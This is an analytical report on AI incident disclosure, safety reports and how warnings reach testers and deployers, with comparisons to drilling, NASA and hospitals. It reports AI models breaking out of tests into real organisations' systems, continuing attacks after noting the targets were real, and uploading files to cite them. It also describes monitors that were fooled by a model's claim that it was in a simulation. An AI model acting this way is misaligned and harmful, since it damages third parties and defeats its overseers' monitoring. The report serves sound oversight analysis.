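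The AI laws would probably not have sped up any of this. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Even if the definition had covered the incident, OpenAI would have reported it to an office in California, which would then have had to contact the staff in Australia who could take the portal offline. Those staff needed the warning most urgently, but they don't belong to any of the three groups above because they neither built nor used the model.

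In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. It remains unclear when the company informed the staff who write its research questions and run its tests. The information was as useful to them as to Services Australia, because a similar question could have sent another model to another government's website the next day.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

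Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hires outside firms to help test how well its models can attack computer systems. The tests are supposed to take place in a sealed environment with fictional targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, knew about the connection.

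The earliest of these incidents happened in April. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and identified the three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular and the organisations affected on 27 July, but still hadn't reached one of them when it published its report on 30 July.

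Press coverage, such as *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026), reported these dates accurately. But the search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved the same outside firm and another misconfigured test. Anthropic disclosed it in a later assessment.

| Case | Time before the developer found it | Time from finding it to notifying those affected |
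|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic, earliest April incident | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, January | At least 6 months | Not stated |

The range for April covers every possible date in that month. Anthropic was much faster to tell people once it knew, but an organisation affected in April still waited at least 88 days, longer than Services Australia did. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything, so until then only Anthropic or its partner could have raised the alarm. To warn people sooner, a company therefore has to find incidents sooner, and a legal deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident doesn't speed up detection.

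### Records that nobody reads

Many events on an oil platform are never written down. In AI tests, by contrast, the computer saves a transcript of everything the model wrote and did, so an incident can be fully recorded without anyone knowing about it.

In one of the Anthropic incidents, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs. In each run it eventually wrote that the company's system was real, and continued the attack. A tester reading this at the time could have stopped the run. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have read the transcripts more thoroughly, watched the logs in real time, and checked every route to the internet before starting.

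People cannot read every transcript. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. At ten minutes each, reading those would take more than 1.5 million hours, the work of about 850 people for a year. Anthropic had Claude review them instead and found no further cases as serious as the four already known. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs, according to Information Age.

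An AI system usually reviews an AI incident record first, and it can misjudge what the record shows. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type of monitor reads a model's written reasoning after a run has finished. It would have missed the most worrying incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. Other monitors, which can block actions during a run, caught the behaviour reliably. A developer that relied only on the first type could honestly report that its monitoring had found nothing, even after a serious incident.

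### Whether later testers knew

The January incident happened before the other three, in a test with a similar fault. If somebody had found the fault then and checked the internet connection of every test from the same firm, the later incidents would probably not have happened. But Anthropic has said nobody knew about the fault until July, so there was no warning to pass on. On Sedco 711, by contrast, the crew knew at once that something had gone wrong.

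It is harder to say whether incident reports reached the people running OpenAI's systems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an incident from October 2025, in which a model that couldn't find a public source for its answer put its own file online so it could cite it. In April 2026, an agent working in a group put files on the public internet during a task that was supposed to use only local files. As in October, a model in the Medicare incident in June couldn't find some information and did something unauthorised to finish the task. Staff who knew about the October incident would have had good reason to restrict internet access during research tests.

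OpenAI may not have known about the October incident by June either. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, describes its six reports as covering behaviour that the company had observed in the last six months. If the October incident is one of the six, OpenAI noticed it at least four months after it happened. It isn't clear when OpenAI noticed it, or whether the people running the June tests had heard about it.

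Senior managers can also know about an incident before testers do. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. The testers may also have known by then, since a company can brief its staff without saying anything in public. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish when it told the teams running similar tests about each incident, in addition to the dates of discovery and outside notice.

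The best example of a warning reaching people who could use it is Anthropic's response to a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and stopped its tests within hours. By contrast, Transocean took over three months to send an advisory about Sedco 711 even to its own rigs. Anthropic also treated the warning as relevant even though OpenAI's models had broken out of a sealed environment and its own had an open connection.

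This is only one case, and probably a more favorable one than most. The Hugging Face incident got wide attention, so nobody at Anthropic needed an alert to find it. A company that read the same disclosure and did nothing would have had no reason to say so publicly. It is also unclear whether a tester or an executive at Anthropic made the connection. This matters because executives won't read about less famous incidents in the news.

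Anyone who acted on Anthropic's July report also needed to read its later assessment. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. A tester at another developer could reasonably have concluded that checking the network was enough. Anthropic later said it should have avoided such strong claims. It now thinks the models tended to misread evidence that the targets were real, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

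Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models took harmful actions in about 30%. The company is unsure how far these results apply outside a simulation. Still, the results suggest that testers should expect some models to attack real targets whenever isolation fails, and should monitor the test as it runs as well as check the network.

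### A route for staff to report

Under the framework OpenAI published in September, any employee can flag a possible incident to the safety and alignment teams. Those teams investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and they consider whether to publish. Gulf News reports that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. A complex case goes on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

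According to Tom's Hardware, the slow track includes cases that affect a third party, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The Medicare case involved a third party, so it would have had no fixed deadline. If the 12-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia.

Delaying publication makes sense because describing an unrepaired weakness in public could help somebody exploit it. The affected organisation should still get a private warning first, and quickly. The company's own testers shouldn't have to wait either, since they don't need the organisation's name or the details of the weakness. The framework's deadlines apply to public disclosure, so a company could meet all of them while its testers learned about an incident from the news.

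Letting any employee flag a case is a sensible start, and much better than the practice at the South African hospitals where nursing assistants couldn't fill in the form. It isn't clear whether employees who flag a case hear what became of it. If not, OpenAI could face the same complaints as the hospitals, particularly about cases it decides not to publish.

### Public incident databases

Deployers' staff and professionals have no access to a developer's transcripts, so they depend on what others publish. Public databases collect AI incidents from many companies. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that covers both incidents and hazards. A typical entry, *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), gives a short AI-generated summary of an outage that affected users in several countries and an explanation of how the event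 fits the database's definitions of an incident or a hazard.

A researcher could use thousands of such entries to study which kinds of failure are becoming more common. The summary is less useful to an office worker whose ChatGPT stopped working, because he already knew that, and it doesn't explain the cause or what to do next time. To help deployers' staff, an entry would need to name the product and version, describe the conditions in which it failed, and give them something to check or switch off.

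Page views are a poor guide to whether these workers use a database, because one researcher who opens 500 entries generates as many views as 500 nurses who open one each. A hospital could test this better by picking one published incident that involved a product its staff use, and asking the staff who supervise the product whether they had heard of the incident and what they had changed in response.

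### Differences from older industries

A relief valve can stay in service for decades, so a report about how it sticks remains useful for years. AI models change much faster. Anthropic found the January incident in August, when the model involved was already an early version of an older model. An employee at a company that deploys AI needs to know whether the reported problem also affects the model the company uses now. The simulated tests suggest that newer Claude models have the same fault less often, so the old report still partly applies. Someone has to retest the newer model and add the result to the report.

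A developer can also run the same AI model for millions of people at once, whereas two valves of the same design wear differently. Suppose a model conceals a mistake once in every 100,000 tasks. A professional who gives it 5,000 tasks a year has about a 5% chance of encountering the problem in that time, and may not recognise it. If users together give the model a million tasks a day, it will conceal about ten mistakes daily. The developer is far better placed than any user to see the pattern, so feedback from the developer to users matters more than feedback to workers does on a drilling rig.

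Because users run copies of the same model, a developer that corrects it or adds a safeguard can also protect all of them at once, whether or not they have read any incident reports. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour in the July report. But the developer can't correct everything remotely. If an insurer has given its agent access to far more files than the job requires, only the insurer's staff can change that.

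Competition makes sharing harder, as it does in offshore drilling. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says the industry has no common standard for disclosing such incidents. The newspaper also notes that Anthropic, Meta and the developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after they happened. A developer that publishes promptly may look less safe than a competitor that never searched its transcripts. Anthropic's response to the Hugging Face disclosure shows that competitors can still learn from each other, but only from incidents that someone has chosen to publish.

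An outside investigator could hear things from testers that would never appear in a company's own report, as NASA does from pilots through its confidential reporting scheme. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, whereas NASA's scheme is permanent.

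Companies also withhold details for security reasons. After the events of July, Anthropic released one transcript and kept the others private to protect the organisations affected. A warning can still be useful without such details, because a tester can act on it without knowing how a model got into anyone's system. Any developer could have sent its testing staff a short message the same day saying, "Check that the test machine really is offline, and stop the run if the model writes that its target is real."

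## AI safety status reports and their readers

AI developers also publish safety information when nothing has gone wrong. The best-known kind is the system card, a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic now also publishes periodic risk reports, and OpenAI has begun to write safety cases for training. A company that sells a diagnostic model to hospitals supplies instructions for use, which cover things such as which patients the model suits. The hospital can then monitor how well the model performs on its own patients.

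| Document | Main readers | When it changes | Decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Customers, outside researchers and the public | With a new model | Whether to use the model, and for what |
| Anthropic's risk report | Company leaders, staff, outside reviewers and the public | Every three to six months | Whether to go on developing and deploying models |
| OpenAI's safety case for training | The senior leaders who approve the training | Before training starts or continues | Whether to start, continue or pause |
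| Instructions for use | The organisation installing the system | When the supplier revises the product | Which patients or tasks to use it for |
| Performance monitoring | The organisation's own staff | As often as the organisation checks | Whether to rely on the system today |

Only performance monitoring covers how well a system works in a particular workplace. A system card mostly describes tests done before release, which can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI observed new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. It then wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. These users worked for OpenAI, whereas a doctor whose hospital had bought a product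 based on such a model would probably depend on the hospital or the supplier to notice the failures.

Developers revise some documents after release. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI writes model reports under EU rules and checks at least every six months whether those on its most capable models need updating. It has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do, or if a new integration increases the risk. Integrations are hard for a developer to monitor alone. If an insurer connects an agent to its payments system, OpenAI may not know the risk has changed unless the insurer tells it.

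### Access to Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic gives its staff access to its risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Under this version, at least 200 employees get the unredacted final report, and all "regular-clearance" staff get one with minimal redactions. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic also publishes a public version.

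The main purpose of sharing the reports with staff seems to be accountability. Anthropic lists the promise to share them among its governance measures and notes that employees who have seen the full report can object if the public version leaves out too much. This is a useful check on managers, but a tester who wants to know which safeguard to watch tomorrow needs different information.

Some of what a tester needs should be in the report. Anthropic has to describe the safeguards on each model covered, how well they work, and any noteworthy cases where its practice departed from what it had described before. This is a little like the information on a Norwegian barrier status panel, except that the panel changes from day to day. A risk report describes the position on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may not appear for another six months. So

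greatest age of the information = 1 month + 6 months = 7 months

At a random point in a six-month cycle, the information in the latest report will be, on average, up to four months old. Anthropic publishes extra analyses between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but it generally leaves changes to its safeguards for the next report. If one team switches off a monitor, testers on other teams may need another way to find out.

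The rule on access doesn't mention outside contractors, but one such contractor, Irregular, built the misconfigured tests in which Claude models got into real companies' systems. If the people who build tests work for one company and the risk reports circulate inside another, a warning could fail to pass between the companies, much as happened between BP and Transocean.

Employees can report possible breaches of Anthropic's scaling policy, anonymously if they like. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. A separate reporting policy, which Anthropic (2026) updated in March, also lets staff make informal inquiries. In the scaling policy itself, Anthropic doesn't promise to tell employees what came of their reports.

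### Who would receive OpenAI's safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

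*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report by 卜, describes who would handle the document, which covers how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors the training. A colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. The document then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the training. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can also see the document, and auditors get enough access to check it.

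Having several vetoes helps most when the reviewers notice different things. Suppose each of three leaders has a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw. If those chances are independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the training team has left out the relevant evidence, all three will probably miss it. The dissent could help if the leaders receive it along with the case. At NASA, by contrast, the contradictory data about the O-rings had disappeared by the time the charts reached the top level.

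It is less clear what the rest of the training staff would see. The team must know much of the material, since it has to answer the dissent. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists "internal transparency" among the guidelines but doesn't say whether everyone who runs the training could see the finished case. The guidelines are more definite about incidents. 卜 reports that during an investigation, OpenAI would publish regular internal updates, and employees could request the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model. If OpenAI does this, a tester could learn about an incident well before the public.

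Two parts of the proposal would work even if most staff never opened a safety case. First, training can't start without one. Transocean could have enforced its requirement for a written plan in the same way, by not letting the crew start the pumps until they had one. Second, if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected training pauses automatically, so an engineer doesn't need the authority to stop it or the courage to wake someone who has that authority. Thezvi would go further and give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all of them.

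By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and has restructured its systems to block that access. This protects people whether or not anyone has read the argument for it, just as removing potassium chloride from a hospital ward does. The block can still fail, so OpenAI has its own strongest models try to break out.

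Doctors and other users shouldn't expect much from these safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment inside or outside the company. Even a perfect safety case for training a model wouldn't show that the model reads a particular hospital's scans well.

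### Receiving a report and reading it

A list of recipients doesn't show that anyone reads a report. Anthropic's figure of at least 200 employees is a number of recipients, but reach is a share of the workers who need the information. If 100 people run tests and only 50 of them receive the full report, it can reach at most half of the testers. If only ten of those 50 read and understand it, it reaches at most 10%.

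Neither Anthropic's policy nor the press accounts of OpenAI's guidelines include a figure for how many staff or customers read such documents. Download and page-view counts wouldn't show this, since a program can download a system card and a person may open it only to find one test score.

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. But the review focuses on procedure rather than results, so a reviewer could confirm that 200 employees had received a report without asking any of them about it. The NHS trusts that claimed to have acted on the feeding-tube alert had the same gap between their records and what ward staff knew.

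To learn more, a developer could pick 50 testers at random a week after each risk report and ask them which safeguard had changed since the previous report and what they now do differently. Also asking about a change that never happened would catch some of the people who are guessing. A hospital could ask its doctors similar questions after a diagnostic model's performance changes, since an email log would show only who received the notice.

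### A hypothetical warning in a hospital

The hospital and all the figures in this example are hypothetical. A hospital uses an AI model to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The model moves suspicious X-rays to the top of the radiologists' queue, while the others wait their turn. Every three months an analyst compares the model's flags with the radiologists' final reports and calculates

sensitivity = cases the model flagged ÷ all cases the radiologists found

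Last quarter the model flagged 184 of 200 cases, or 92%. This quarter it flagged 164 of 200, or 82%.

The analyst can see this only because somebody also reads the X-rays that the model didn't flag. If the hospital checked only the flagged ones, it would find false alarms but no missed cases. The hospital also needs enough cases. In a small hospital with 20 cases a quarter, the model would miss four or more in about 7% of quarters even if its sensitivity were still 92%, so four misses would be weak evidence that its sensitivity had fallen.

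The analyst then separates the results by X-ray machine. The model flagged 130 of 140 cases on the older machines, about the same share as before, but only 34 of 60 on a new portable machine in intensive care. A hospital-wide notice that sensitivity has fallen to 82% would needlessly worry doctors who use the older machines and badly understate the problem in intensive care, where the model misses 43% of cases. No system card could have contained this finding, because it comes from using this model with this particular machine.

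The hospital should first send every X-ray from the portable machine to the top of the queue, whether or not the model has flagged it. This protects patients even before doctors have read a warning, though other patients' X-rays will wait longer. Doctors still need the warning, because some have learned to treat the lack of a flag as reassurance. The head of radiology writes one: "The AI misses about four in ten collapsed lungs on X-rays from the new portable machine. If you suspect one, phone the radiologist, even if there is no flag."

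| Step | Owner | Message | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Analyst | The model missed 36 of 200 cases, 26 of them on the portable machine | A radiologist looks at the 36 X-rays again |
| Write | Head of radiology | The two-sentence warning | An intensive care doctor explains it back |
| Send | Intensive care manager | The warning, addressed by name to tonight's shift leader | The shift leader confirms and lists the doctors on duty |
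| Open | Shift leader | The warning, read aloud at handover | The shift leader finds any doctor who missed handover, including agency staff |
| Understand | Doctor on shift | "You suspect a collapsed lung and there's no flag. What do you do?" | The doctor gives the right answer before starting work |
| Use | Doctor on shift | A phone call to the radiologist | The analyst compares calls with X-ray requests that mention a suspected collapsed lung |

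The hospital shouldn't wait to act until it knows why the model fails on the new machine. The machine produces about 60 cases a quarter and the model misses 43% of them, so each week of delay would mean about two more missed cases. Radiologists would find most of these eventually, but a patient with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait in the normal queue. The supplier can investigate the cause later, and should check whether other hospitals use the same machine.

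If a doctor reports a case that the model missed after the warning went out, the analyst should reply with what the hospital has learned and whether the advice has changed. Somebody also has to withdraw the warning once the supplier has fixed the model and the hospital has retested it. Otherwise doctors will keep phoning about a problem that no longer exists, and may be less likely to believe the next warning.

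### Where these practices come from

All five practices in the example (a named recipient, a short local message, a stated action, a test of understanding and a reply) come from other industries. The evidence for them varies a lot, and none of it involved AI.

The health care trials of feedback give the stated action the best support. But those trials mostly concerned prescribing and ordering tests, so a doctor deciding whether to trust an AI flag might respond differently.

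The idea of naming a recipient comes from offshore drilling, where Transocean alerted nobody on the Deepwater Horizon to its advisory of 5 April. One disaster can't show how often a named recipient would have helped. OpenAI's guidelines already include something similar, since a priority alert can go to an on-call person, according to The Indian Express. In AI, the practice is still a proposal, and it is some way from being tested for whether that person responds correctly.

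The case for short, local messages comes from the NHS alert on needle-free connectors and the 60-page work method statements on construction sites. These examples explain why long or unfamiliar documents fail but don't measure how much shorter ones help. Shortening is also risky, as the NASA charts showed. The head of radiology could put a phone number at the bottom of the warning so a doctor with an unusual case can ask about the evidence.

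The test of understanding comes from the NHS study of feeding tubes, where it revealed a problem that didn't show in the official records. But the test didn't make anyone check a tube properly. In the example, the shift leader therefore has to correct a wrong answer on the spot, because otherwise the test only produces another record.

The evidence is weakest for replying to people who file reports, because feedback was only slightly linked to reporting rates at NHS trusts. Replying to a doctor who reports a missed case is still worth trying, since it takes little effort and lets the hospital correct any misunderstanding.

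A hospital with several AI systems could compare these practices by sending the full monitoring report to a randomly chosen half of its wards and the short warning, with a question at handover, to the rest. A week later, an interviewer who didn't know which version each ward had received would ask the doctors what to do when there is no flag. If the fault is dangerous, every ward should get the interim protection first, so that the trial doesn't leave some patients exposed.

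### The costs of more messages

Five good practices applied to every change in every AI system would soon become clutter. The King County study gives a rough idea of the cost. Each additional weekly message went with 41% lower odds of recalling a particular one. Suppose a doctor has an even chance of remembering a warning, which means odds of 1. If the same relationship held for messages about AI, the chances would be

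- with one more message a week: 0.59 ÷ 1.59 = 37%
- with two more: 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 26%

The study behind that relationship wasn't randomized and concerned public health messages, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold in other settings. Even so, a hospital should message doctors only when the news changes what they should do, and leave the monthly sensitivity figures to the analyst, who needs them to spot a fall. By the same rule, a model's testers wouldn't need to read about every update to a safety case.

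Too strict a rule can also keep useful information from doctors, because the analyst may think a small change irrelevant when an experienced doctor would recognise it as part of a larger problem. An optional page of past results would give doctors a chance to notice such changes with little extra effort.

### Confidentiality

Developers have some good reasons to limit what they share. Anthropic may remove material from a risk report to obey the law, protect its technology, keep dangerous information from people who could misuse it, or protect someone's privacy. It must disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to explain the reason. It requires a full outside review at least when the report covers models that cross its threshold for automating AI research and the redactions stop readers from judging the overall risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a public or private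 outside review of all or part of any risk report.

Outside assessors can face similar limits. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. A tester at OpenAI might therefore tell an assessor about a fault that colleagues who read only the published report would never learn of. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

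Staff who are unsure what they may share could also keep quiet inside the company. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three had worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which rules applied. OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

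The two accounts conflict on whether the rules were clear, and neither measures whether employees now say less. Even without settling that dispute, a company can reduce the uncertainty by marking each safety case and risk report with the teams allowed to read it, and by attaching a short version that staff may forward to contractors. An engineer who finds a fault would then know whether they could tell the outside firm running the test.
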